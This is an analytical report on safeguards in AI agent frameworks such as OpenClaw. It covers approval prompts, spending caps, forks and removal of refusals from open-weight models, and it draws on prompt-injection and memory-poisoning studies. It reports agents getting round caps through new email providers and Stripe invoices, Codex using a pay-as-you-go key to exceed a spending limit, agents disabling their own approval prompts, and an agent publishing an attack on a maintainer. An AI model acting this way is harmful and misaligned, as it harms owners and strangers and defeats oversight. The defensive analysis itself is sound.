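*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a working OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and the computer's files. In one attack, a message gets the agent to record a web address as the owner's backup location. In a later session, a request to copy some settings "to my backup location" makes the agent upload the owner's passwords and keys to the attacker. Planting text in the files that describe the agent and its owner raised the rate of harmful actions from 10% to 33% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant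 of four models, and from 27% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then added an instruction to AGENTS.md that required the agent to show the owner any change to SOUL.md, its memory or similar files that could affect its later behavior, and to wait for approval before making it. They tested this with hostile changes and with legitimate ones, such as noting a contact's details.

| Model | Hostile changes made, before and after the instruction | Legitimate changes made, before and after the instruction |
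|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can't distinguish hostile changes from legitimate ones, and that protecting the files nearly stops the agent from learning. Their way of counting changes undermines this conclusion. They compared the files before and after each attempt and counted a change only if the agent had made it. But the agent was instructed not to write anything until the owner approved, and the paper describes no step in which an owner gave approval. A legitimate change awaiting approval would therefore count as blocked.

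An agent that followed the instruction perfectly would score zero in both columns, and Gemini and GPT-5.4 nearly did. The low figures for legitimate changes probably reflect obedience more than an inability to learn. In practice, the owner would have to answer one question for each lasting change, which is far less restrictive than a freeze, though some owners would eventually approve changes without reading them. Measuring the protection properly would require owners to answer the questions and researchers to record which changes survived.

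The figures for Sonnet are less reassuring because it made about one in six of the hostile changes without waiting, even though the instruction was in its prompt. The results also combine several files, so there is no separate rate for SOUL.md.

An operator who wants a firmer guarantee can deny the agent permission to write to SOUL.md, as the Columbia researchers did. The agent could still suggest changes in the chat, and the operator could paste in the good ones. Few people need their assistant's character to change quickly, so this would be a sensible default even if the memory files stay writable.

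### How much a line of caution can do

The best evidence on cautions like those in SOUL.md comes from another part of the same study. Wang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 twelve requests that could lead to harm, such as refunding a batch of payments, and ran each five times. They counted a run as harmful only if the agent acted without checking first. With no planted text, 16 of the 60 runs (26.7%) were harmful. They then added a few general principles to AGENTS.md, including confirming before acting on outside systems and taking extra care with anything irreversible, and the number fell to 8 of 60 (13.3%).

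With so few runs, chance could explain some of that drop, but a halving is plausible and adding the text takes almost no effort. The principles were much less effective once an attacker had altered the agent's files or add-ons, with harmful actions in 49% to 75% of runs, depending on what the attacker had changed.

A more specific text did better. The researchers wrote a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with real consequences, with questions such as whether the owner had clearly requested it and whether it could be undone. In runs with no planted text, one in 60 was harmful with the checklist loaded at the start of each session, compared with ten in 60 when the researchers only installed it and left the agent to open it. OpenClaw loads SOUL.md automatically, which is an advantage, but the file's single line about checking is much vaguer than the checklist.

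A default personality file can therefore reduce honest mistakes and some overeager behavior, if the operator keeps the file's cautions and gives no orders that conflict with them. It protects much less against instructions planted in text the agent reads, and not at all against an operator who wants to cause harm.

OpenClaw's developers could make cautions such as the line about checking before public actions last longer by moving them from SOUL.md to the safety text that OpenClaw already adds to the system prompt. People rewrite SOUL.md because they find their agent bland, and they can delete a rule about public posts along with the bland sentences around it. In the added safety text, the rule would survive both a change of tone and the agent's own edits. The model could still ignore it, and an instruction like "you respond, dont ask me" could still override it. A limit on publishing enforced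 in code would have held MJ Rathbun's post back whatever the personality file contained.

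## What limits on publishing, sending and spending can prevent

A framework can limit what leaves the operator's computer by asking a person first, delaying the action, capping the amount or restricting the destination. Only some of these limits could have stopped the agent MJ Rathbun from attacking Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer who had closed the agent's code proposal.

A list of permitted websites probably wouldn't have stopped the agent from publishing its 1,100-word post, because GitHub hosted the agent's blog and the agent also needed GitHub to submit code. NVIDIA has removed GitHub from NemoClaw's baseline list, but anyone running a coding agent in NemoClaw would have to add it back. A narrower access key could have let the agent propose code without letting it change the blog. Even then, the agent could have pasted the same text into a comment on its proposal.

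### Approval before publishing

An approval step would have held the draft until the operator approved it. But this operator usually told the agent to respond without asking, so they might well have approved the draft without opening it.

Approval also depends on what the approver sees. An agent could truthfully describe the attack as "a blog post about my experience contributing to matplotlib". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested the effect of such descriptions on 15 language models acting as approvers. In one case, a user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that separate code had generated from the actual request, with both recipients listed.

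The models caught 30% of all the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. These results don't show how often people would catch a bad post, but people would also need to see the text to object to it.

What the agent sends or publishes also has to match the approved text. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test this in eight frameworks. In four of them, including LangGraph, a person or program with access to the paused run could change the action after approval. They also found no framework that keeps a signed record of approvals that an outsider could check. Such a record would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case, where the main evidence about what the operator knew is the operator's own account.

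### Waiting periods

A framework could hold each public post for a day so that the operator can cancel it. The most important setting is what happens if the operator doesn't respond. If the framework published the post anyway, the delay would have done little for Shambaugh, because the operator was barely supervising the agent. If it discarded the post, the attack would probably never have appeared, but neither would the agent's harmless posts. An operator who wanted an agent that blogs by itself would soon turn the limit off.

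A delay might also give the agent time to reconsider, but MJ Rathbun's later apology is weak evidence for this. The apology came after the attack was public and people had objected to it, and an unpublished draft would not have drawn those objections.

Deleting a post later is a poor substitute for delaying publication. Accounts differ on whether the attack stayed online, but Particle News reported that a saved version was still accessible after the post came down.

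### Harms that grow with volume

Caps work best against harm that accumulates from many small actions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and made no sales. One, running Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and advertised a résumé service to them.

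Suppose the framework had let each agent send 20 emails a day:

7 agents × 3 days × 20 emails = 420 emails

The table compares that cap with a limit of one blog post an hour for MJ Rathbun.

| | Without the cap | With the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the seven agents | 2,797 | 420 at most | At least 85% |
| The post attacking Shambaugh | 1 | 1 | None |

A cap on code proposals would help maintainers facing hundreds of weak ones, but MJ Rathbun's dispute with matplotlib began with a single proposal. A cap can prevent serious damage from a single message only if it allows no messages at all.

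A cap on total messages can also fail to prevent harm to one person. One job seeker reported getting about three emails a day from the résumé service, which a limit of 20 a day would allow. A limit of one message to each stranger, unless they reply, would have protected this person better.

Agents can also switch to a channel that has no cap. When an agent running Qwen 3.8 reached its email provider's limit, it bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more messages before that company blocked it too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, which the agent called "a legitimate workaround for delivery" in its reasoning. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. The providers' limits did restrict email, but a framework's cap on all outgoing messages would have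 helped with the invoices only if its developer had thought to count them.

Requests for approval also need a cap, because an agent can keep asking until someone says yes. Kodathala and colleagues found no cap in any of the seven frameworks where they could measure it, and in five of them a single model turn could create 20 requests. In their simulations, repeated asking always got approval without a cap, and still did 45–60% of the time with one. Those rates depend on assumptions about how often a person makes mistakes, but they suggest that even a good cap leaves the agent several chances.

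### Payments split into small parts

If a framework asks for approval only when a payment exceeds $100, an agent can send $1,000 as 20 payments of $50. Kodathala and colleagues tested this splitting in a scripted attack on simulated accounts. The attack succeeded every time without a limit on the total, and never with one. By default, their system requires a new approval once an agent's activity for one user reaches five actions or a total of $200 within ten minutes. The user's earlier permission for "similar" payments doesn't satisfy this requirement.

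The result shows that the total has to be limited, but the time period matters too. An agent that stayed just under $200 in every ten-minute period could spend almost $28,800 in a day:

$200 × 6 × 24 = $28,800

The scripted attack didn't proceed this slowly. The system also requires approval for the first payment to a new recipient, so the agent would need at least one. A daily limit would still be sensible.

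Real payment systems can have the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, lets a user set a budget, but the developer who builds on it has to keep the running total. If the developer doesn't, two payments that are each below the budget can both go through even if together they exceed it.

### What a spending cap counts

Agents also spend money on the models they use. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which 21% of companies couldn't stop such spending in real time.

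Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of agents, lets operators set a budget for each agent, each project and the whole team. According to Paperclip's *Set a budget for every agent. Get a receipt for every run*, the program warns the operator at 80% of the budget and pauses the agent at 100%. It counts a run's cost only when the run finishes, so an agent with a $50 cap that has spent $47 can complete a $6 run and stop at $53. Other runs under way at the same time can push the total higher.

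*Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports a much larger overshoot in relative terms. Two test runs with a one-cent limit stopped only after their estimated use had reached about 48 and 40 cents. These amounts were tiny, but the same method of enforcing a limit could be costly if one run used hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. A stricter system would set aside the most a call could cost before starting it, and refuse the call if the budget couldn't cover it.

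Paperclip's cap has a more serious gap for people who run agents through a monthly Claude or ChatGPT subscription, because it records each of those runs as costing $0. An agent with a $1 cap could do work worth $5 at the provider's ordinary prices, and none of it would count toward the cap. Recording $0 is reasonable accounting, since the subscriber pays a flat fee, but it means the cap can't stop a runaway agent from using up the subscription's whole allowance. A limit on the number of runs, or on the amount of text the model processes, would work with either kind of billing.

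Paperclip handles unknown prices a little better. According to Paperclip's *Costs*, the program marks usage as "unpriced" when it can't determine the cost, so the operator can tell it apart from free usage. The program still has no amount to count toward a dollar cap.

An agent can also spend money that its framework never records. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer describes how Codex reached the limit while analyzing images and videos, then wrote scripts that used a pay-as-you-go access key from a settings file in its working folder. The developer's bill for the month was over $800, although they had set a $600 limit with the provider. This is one person's account, but the agent needed no unusual skill to do what it describes. Keeping the key out of the agent's folder would have been a better safeguard than a cap in the framework.

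Sellers can also cap spending, whatever framework the buyer uses. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses the chosen services when estimated costs exceed the budget. The services resume automatically at the start of the next budget period, so an agent that is still running could start spending again.

None of these caps would have helped Shambaugh much, because a blog post costs very little to write. A very tight budget might have stopped the agent sooner, but probably not before the attack, which came early in its activity.

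### Labels that identify the agent

MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, so Shambaugh knew that matplotlib's rule for the task applied. A label like this can save volunteers time. If closing a labeled proposal takes one minute and reviewing an unlabeled one takes 20, 30 proposals take half an hour with labels and ten hours without them.

The label didn't prevent the attack or name the person responsible for the agent. If it had named the operator, Shambaugh could have complained to them directly, and the operator might have supervised the agent more closely. Moltbook partly addresses this by connecting a new agent to its owner's Twitter account, though not necessarily to a real name. A screenshot from Willison shows that the agent sends its owner a link, and the owner then posts on Twitter to verify ownership.

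A framework could by default label every post and code proposal as the work of an agent. This would help most with well-meaning operators who hadn't thought to disclose the agent. An operator who wants to hide the agent can edit the open-source framework to remove the label, or tell the agent to write under a person's name.

### Limits set by the receiving site

Operators can't switch off limits set by the site that receives the agent's work. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* makes each contributor responsible for what they submit, however they produced it. It bars agents from independently opening proposals or commenting, and people from using AI to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. The form for new code proposals includes a question about whether and how the contributor used AI. The project may ban people who harm it through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

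The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another widely used Python library, also requires contributors to disclose AI use. They must be able to explain the code themselves and may not use AI to write the description of a proposal.

These rules are written for people, and an agent may never read them. Someone still has to recognize that a proposal came from an agent before closing it. In MJ Rathbun's case the rule worked as intended, but enforcing it led to the attack.

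GitHub also enforces some limits that maintainers can set. They can lock a discussion, as matplotlib's maintainers did after the attack, so that only members of the project can add to it. They can also temporarily restrict comments and new proposals to people who have contributed before. That would have kept out MJ Rathbun's ten-day-old account, but also the human newcomers for whom matplotlib had reserved the task.

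Moltbook limits how often each agent can post. According to Implexa, which hosts a copy of the site's instructions for agents, an established agent can post once every 30 minutes and a new one once every two hours, with up to 50 comments a day. These limits stop one agent from flooding the site, but they allow a very large total. Tunguz (2026) counted more than 37,000 agents early in 2026, when the site was receiving 36,905 posts a day, up from 42 just three days before. At one post every 30 minutes, that many agents could publish about 1.8 million posts a day:

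37,000 × 48 = 1,776,000

A site that wants to limit the total has to cap all agents together or make new accounts harder to create.

Each site can also control only what appears on it. Matplotlib's maintainers could close the proposal and lock the discussion, but they couldn't remove a post from the agent's blog. GitHub hosted the blog and could have removed the post, but most likely only after someone found and reported it.

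## Whether safeguards that anyone can remove are worth having

An operator can remove any limit in an open-source framework, whereas GitHub can enforce its limits on anyone who posts there. The framework's limits therefore stop only people who are willing to keep them, which is one objection to building them. But those people may cause most of the harm, through mistakes, instructions planted in what their agents read, and settings they have never looked at.

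### From a changed setting to a retrained model

The table lists the ways to lose a safeguard, roughly in order of what each costs in time, money or performance.

| Way | Who does it | Usual reason | Does the operator know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | The operator | Prompts interrupt the work | Usually |
| Using a wrapper, a program that launches another agent and sets its options | The wrapper's developer | Nobody is there to answer prompts | Often not |
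| Running a fork | The fork's developer | New features, fewer restrictions or a different design | Only if the fork describes its changes well |
| Switching to another model | The operator | Price, privacy or fewer refusals | Knows about the switch, but perhaps not about the lost resistance to attacks |
| Retraining or editing an open-weight model | A researcher, hobbyist or company | To remove its refusals | Yes, if the model's name or description mentions it |

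Only the first person to make a fork or alter a model has to do all the work. Everyone else can download the result, so even the hardest method on the list can be easy for an ordinary user.

People who change the setting themselves usually want to get more done. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison describes telling a room of Claude Code enthusiasts that they should always skip permission prompts, and then that they never should; only the first statement got a cheer. He says Claude Code without prompts feels like a different product because the ordinary mode demands constant attention.

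### How Paperclip launches Claude Code

A wrapper may remove a safeguard without the operator choosing to. Paperclip, a program for managing teams of agents, can run Claude Code as one of its workers. Paperclip's *Claude Code* page lists a setting named `dangerouslySkipPermissions`, which is on by default. Paperclip's developers explain that they run Claude Code in a mode designed for use by other programs, with no person at the keyboard, so a permission prompt would go unanswered and the job would stall.

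The reason is sound, but Anthropic recommends skipping all checks only in "isolated containers and VMs", where the agent can't reach anything valuable. Paperclip's standard setup runs Claude Code on the same machine as Paperclip. If the walking club's secretary installs Paperclip on a family laptop to manage a newsletter agent and a website agent, both will work there without permission prompts, even if the secretary has never opened Claude Code's settings.

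If the agent skipped all permission checks, the secretary would lose both the permission prompts and the reviewing model that Claude Code's auto mode now provides by default.

The framework could instead refuse any action that would normally need approval when an agent runs unattended, and let the agent try something else. Paperclip's newer method of connecting to Claude Code, the preferred option where the computer supports it, denies requests that nobody can answer. But Paperclip still lists skipping permissions as the default and doesn't explain how the two settings interact. An agent that skips its checks would have little reason to send a request that could be denied.

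Claude Code now seems to offer a similar option of its own. The guide *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), from the software company Morph, lists a setting from September that denies anything that would cause a prompt during an unattended run. If Paperclip's developers adopted it, they would also need to supply a good allowlist, or many jobs would fail at their first unlisted command.

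When OpenClaw launches Claude Code, it uses Claude Code's ordinary permission mode, even if the operator's launch options include skipping the checks. It then applies OpenClaw's own command policy to each request, so an operator can tighten permissions for every agent in one place. By default, however, that policy approves every command.

Wrappers can add safeguards as easily as they remove them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, adds them to OpenClaw. Either way, the wrapper's developer sets the defaults, and users mostly keep them.

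### What OpenClaw's forks change

By 26 August 2026, OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Few are likely to be separate products, because outside contributors normally have to fork a project on GitHub before they can propose a change, and many never touch the copy again. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people run a modified OpenClaw.

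Stars roughly indicate how much attention each project gets. The OpenClaw figures are from August and the rest are from June, when ClawClones' *The Pulse of OpenClaw Clones* was tracking 43 forks, rewrites and rivals.

| Project | What it offers | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The original | 388,000 |
| ZeroClaw | A rewrite for very cheap hardware | 31,965 |
| IronClaw | More isolation and safer defaults | about 12,500 |
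| SafeClaw | Work on the operator's own machine, without a paid model service | 279 |
| OpenGork | An "uncensored" agent | 110 |

OpenGork is a set of scripts around xAI's Grok models, with a "Heretic Mode". ClawClones' *OpenGork* (2026) found no official releases and no mentions of it on Reddit. That profile is weak evidence, since it relies heavily on AI-written analysis and recommends OpenGork to "security-sensitive" users despite scoring its sandboxing 2 out of 10. Still, there is no sign that many people use it. IronClaw, which offers more protection, had over 100 times as many stars.

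OpenGork's main selling point is a less restricted model, not a less restricted framework. A fork that only removed OpenClaw's command prompts would have little to offer, because OpenClaw has started without them since April.

A fork can also become less safe because its owner doesn't update it. One copy of OpenClaw on GitHub had 14,841 commits (saved sets of changes) and no stars in August, when the original had more than 80,000 commits. The copy may have no users, but anyone who installed it would lack most of the year's security work.

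That work was extensive. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May 2026, a period of 105 days. At that rate, a fork that fell four weeks behind would miss the fixes for about 160 of them:

602 ÷ 105 × 28 ≈ 160

Some of those flaws would be minor, or in code the fork had dropped. But the fork's owner would have to check each one, and many owners won't. Steinberger told GitHub that companies often end up "just maintaining a fork and not caring" instead of contributing their fixes.

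Commercial products built on OpenClaw can also fall behind on security fixes. The security company 360 used an AI agent to look for flaws in OpenClaw and ten related products. One business product included a copy of OpenClaw that still had a known flaw in its login checks, according to 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026). Developers of such products have to wait for OpenClaw's fix, then package and test it. If they have changed OpenClaw heavily, the new version may not work with their additions.

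Adding a safeguard doesn't guarantee that a fork or rewrite is safer. One rewrite that 360 examined required new devices to enter a six-digit code and limited how often each visitor could guess it, but it identified visitors by information they could fake, so an attacker could pose as many visitors and keep guessing. Another product scanned add-ons for hostile code before running them, but restoring a backup could replace an add-on's files without a scan. 360 confirmed four flaws in OpenClaw and 19 across the other ten products. These totals don't show which products are safer, because 360 may have searched some more thoroughly than others.

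A product can add a visible filter and still be more dangerous overall than the framework it is built on. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. One of them, KimiClaw, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a filter that rejects messages containing certain sensitive file locations. When KimiClaw and plain OpenClaw ran the same model, Kimi K2.5, attacks that tried to spread to other computers succeeded 66.7% of the time in KimiClaw and 8.3% in OpenClaw. The percentages match eight successes and one success in 12 tests, so the exact gap is uncertain. The researchers attribute the gap to KimiClaw's more powerful tools and looser control while it runs.

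### How easily an open-weight model stops refusing

Safeguards are easy to remove from open-weight models as well as from frameworks, although people who think safety belongs in the model sometimes cite this as a weakness of frameworks. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, using a single graphics processor.

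Newer models aren't consistently harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent releases from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors. "Abliteration" means editing a model's parameters to remove its refusals. The researchers tried two types of abliteration and counted how often each altered model still refused harmful requests, using 972 requests in all.

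| Type of method | Least improvement from the older to the newer model | Most improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a pattern linked to refusal | 1.2 points fewer refusals (Mistral Small) | 36.9 points more refusals (Olmo) |
| Searching automatically for an effective edit | 26.0 points fewer refusals (Gemma) | 34.4 points more refusals (Qwen) |

Safeguards were clearly harder to remove from some newer models. But a person who wants an uncensored model can choose whichever combination of model and removal method works best, including an older release, because developers can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

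Removing refusals can also change unrelated behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two open-weight models and their uncensored versions a series of decisions. The original models made a combined 10,800 decisions without refusing any, yet the uncensored versions decided differently. One was more confident than its original and the other was less confident. The operator of a club blog who picks an uncensored model to avoid needless refusals may therefore also get an agent with different judgment about ordinary tasks.

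An operator can't edit the parameters of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer can close the account of someone who misuses it. The model's refusals are therefore harder to remove than a framework's safeguards or the refusals trained into an open-weight model, although an operator can avoid them by switching to an open-weight model.

### Accidents and deliberate harm

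How much a removable safeguard is worth depends mainly on who causes the harm. Suppose 10,000 people run an agent and 100 of them want to hurt someone. Those 100 cause five incidents each in a year, for a total of 500. The other 9,900 each have a one-in-five chance of an accident, which adds 1,980. The framework's developers now introduce a default that prevents half of all accidents for people who keep it, and 80% of the well-meaning operators do:

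1,980 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 792

The default prevents 792 of the 2,480 incidents, or 32%, even though it stops no malicious operators. If each deliberate incident does ten times as much damage as an accident, it prevents only about 11% of the damage. The default would still be worth having, but other people would need to deal with most of the harm.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are mostly unknown. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, which suggests that most sessions keep some protection. That may not be true of OpenClaw, because Claude Code users are often programmers and many OpenClaw users aren't. Nobody has counted agent accidents and deliberate misuse in a way that allows a comparison.

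Some accidents also happen because well-meaning people remove a safeguard, as in many of the file-misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. A default can't help these people if it annoys them into turning it off. Developers therefore need to consider how many people will keep a safeguard as well as how much it blocks.

### Open databases and factory passwords

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a developer forgets to permit something, users soon complain and the developer fixes it, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed because everything seems to work. They also thought protection should be easy enough to use that people would apply it routinely, which has been difficult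 to achieve with permission prompts.

MongoDB, a popular database program, is an example of the harm an unsafe default can do. By default, older versions accepted connections from any computer that could reach them and didn't require a password. Many people put such databases on the internet without realizing that strangers could open them. Attackers needed no special skill to get in, and in late 2016 they began deleting the contents and leaving ransom notes. By the second week of January 2017, the researchers Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan had counted about 27,000 affected databases.

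In 2014, MongoDB's developers restricted new installations from their main Linux packages to local connections by default. In late 2017, they extended this default to every version of the program. Anyone could reverse it by editing one setting, and critics call such safeguards pointless.

MongoDB's safer default, which allowed only local access, didn't solve the problem of exposed databases. In 2015, John Matherly, who runs Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, found that many exposed databases used a version with the safer default, and concluded that their owners had changed it. In July 2020, ZDNet reported ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases, about 47% of all those reachable from the internet. Far more people were using MongoDB by then than in 2017, so comparing the two years can't show what would have happened under the old default. The safer default protected people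 who needed only local access, but it did little for those who opened the database to remote access without setting a password.

OpenClaw may have a similar problem. Its gateway accepts only local connections by default, yet *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of those had serious security risks, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 through known flaws. The figures are second-hand, and a reachable installation may still require a login. But if they are roughly right, many operators, or the hosting companies and wrappers they used, changed the default. A safer design would keep some protection when the operator opens the gateway, as OpenClaw does by requiring a login for remote connections.

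Factory passwords raise the same issue. In 2016, the Mirai malware spread through cameras and home routers by trying about 60 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory defaults. It controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. California has banned shared default passwords on new connected devices since January 2020, and the United Kingdom since April 2024. Owners can still choose a weak password, but the laws are meant to protect the much larger group who never change the password. Their effect will take years to measure because people keep old cameras and routers for a long time.

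### Tools for attackers and defenders

A safe default can do little to prevent misuse when attackers and defenders want the software for the same purpose. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked computers on a network for known weaknesses. Critics feared that it would let unskilled people break into systems everywhere, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over it. The predicted wave of attacks didn't come, and defenders soon had a free program that detected SATAN's scans.

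Farmer later used an extended version to survey about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and government agencies. About two thirds had serious weaknesses, compared with about a third in a smaller random sample. The weaknesses already existed, and the tool let the sites' owners find them. That is the strongest argument for releasing powerful software without restrictions, but it is most convincing when defenders can fix what they find.

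Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, included working attacks that security staff could run against their own systems. Criminals used it too. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control infected computers. Metasploit accounted for 10.5% of them and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, for 13.5%. These figures show heavy misuse, but not how many of the attacks would have happened with other tools.

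Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, screens its customers, so its restrictions are much stronger than a setting in an open-source framework. Criminals got around them by using stolen or cracked copies. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and a health-industry group won a US court order that let them disrupt servers running those copies. In June 2024, police in several countries reported 690 internet addresses linked to unauthorized use, and service providers took down 593 of them.

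Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike it observed had fallen by 80% in two years, even though attackers had already removed the software's restrictions. The drop came from continued action against servers, with help from courts, police and hosting companies. But Fortra sells the product and counted the copies itself. Some criminals had also already moved to alternatives such as Sliver, which is free and open source, so the figure doesn't show that attacks declined overall.

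### The filter in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is closer to an open-weight agent. Its developers released the image-generating model in August 2022 with a "safety checker", which compared each finished image with a list of unwanted concepts and blanked out the image if it matched any of them. The checker was ordinary code outside the model, and a user could remove it with a small edit.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter looked for sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Its developers hadn't published the list of what it looked for, which made it harder for others to find the gaps and improve the filter.

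The filter did not stop people who wanted the worst material. In autumn 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal images of child sexual abuse, and it reported that offenders were using open-source image models on their own computers. Nobody measured how often the filter blocked images that ordinary users didn't want, so its benefits are unknown.

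The developers then tried to build more of the protection into the model by removing most explicit material from the images they used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained about the results and stayed with the older version, and the developers loosened the filtering in the next release. Moving the safeguard into the model made it harder to remove, but people could still use the model they had already downloaded. Developers of open-weight agents will face the same choice about whether to build safeguards into the model.

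### A database does not decide to act

These precedents support safer defaults, but they come from software that does only what a person or another program tells it, whereas an agent may be able to change its own settings. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41349*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.28 had a flaw that let an agent silently disable its own approval prompts. A fork made before that release and not updated since may still have the flaw.

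The operator should be able to remove a safeguard, but the agent shouldn't. This is difficult to arrange when the agent runs under the operator's account, because the computer may treat their changes the same way. Keeping the settings under a separate account, as NemoClaw does with some of its limits by placing them outside the sandbox, would make the difference clearer.

A model's behavior can also depend on what it believes about its safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, counted on access controls to catch its requests for passwords. A wrapper that turns off a safeguard should therefore notify both the model and the operator. This wouldn't guarantee caution, since Kimi-K3 once took an approval setting of "never" as a reason not to stop.

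Limiting a new MongoDB database to local connections hardly inconveniences a person who is trying it on a laptop. But an agent is useful because it can act, so restrictions often take away something its operator wants, and the operator is more likely to remove them.

An agent can supply more judgment than an attack tool. The network scanner SATAN gives its users a list of weaknesses, and they have to work out what to do with it. An agent with a capable, uncensored model can plan the next steps itself, so a lack of skill, which once limited many attackers, is less of an obstacle. The calm after SATAN's release is therefore weak evidence that unrestricted agents will be harmless.

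Saltzer and Schroeder's advice applies well to an agent that might change its own limits. OpenClaw had rules to stop the model from changing certain settings, but the rules left out several important ones. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* describes how a model influenced by planted text could make lasting changes to the sandbox, the gateway's login and other protections. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.20 by blocking changes to more settings. A list of forbidden changes still fails when someone adds a new safety setting and forgets to include it. A list of the few settings the model may change would instead fail by refusing a harmless request, which the operator could then approve.

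## Who maintains the defaults and who answers when they fail

Someone has to maintain any list of settings that an agent may not change. At OpenClaw, a small paid staff, volunteers, and engineers from companies that use the software share this work. They also choose the default settings for new users. The law mostly leaves open who is responsible for a bad choice.

### From one developer to a foundation

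Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, joined OpenAI on 14 February 2026, and the project began moving to a foundation, which launched publicly in July. Between those dates, the developers changed the default so that commands run without approval. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes the project when volunteers still managed it and struggled to keep pace.

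According to the launch announcement on OpenClaw's website, the foundation is a US non-profit with ten full-time employees. Six are engineers, and the others handle partnerships, finance, community and hiring. The University of Michigan is the largest donor. The announcement also lists OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company as major donors but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how long the money will last.

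Companies also contribute staff. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security and other work, and Red Hat, a founding member of the foundation, has a team that includes a core maintainer. These companies have good reasons to care about security, but mainly in business products, where an administrator sets the permissions. They have less at stake in the default settings on a family laptop.

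Steinberger still makes the final decisions. "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," according to the announcement. He also leads a team at OpenAI, which donates to the foundation, supports the project's use of AI models and makes a rival framework, Codex. OpenAI has promised to keep OpenClaw independent. The foundation has set up councils on agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment, but the announcement mentions no group that could overrule Steinberger on a default.

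### Twelve security reports a day

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 reports of possible security flaws, as Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog. That is about 12 a day:

1,309 ÷ 110 ≈ 12

If each report took half an hour to check, checking them all would take six hours a day, seven days a week. The maintainers closed 746 of the reports (57%) as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports marked "critical".

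One of Steinberger's examples of a silly report is the complaint that an agent can run commands, which is the product's purpose. But the person who sends such a report can be right that this is dangerous even if it isn't a bug, and a process for sorting bugs has no category for that concern.

Steinberger used to publish releases alone. Now a foundation employee shares the work, each release follows a script and needs sign-off, and automated tests run an agent on every proposed change. Most maintainers still have other jobs, and they have to watch for people trying to earn their trust dishonestly. GitHub quotes Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, describing contributors who copied other people's proposals to build up a record of accepted work.

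### Company frameworks and volunteer frameworks

OpenAI maintains Codex CLI, and Google maintains Gemini CLI. Both tools are open source, but each company pays the people who work on its tool and trains the models the tool usually runs. Each company can therefore adjust the model and the framework together, and can afford to test a default before changing it. Anthropic did such testing for Claude Code when it hired more than a thousand testers to compare human approval with auto mode. OpenClaw's developers published no test results with their April change.

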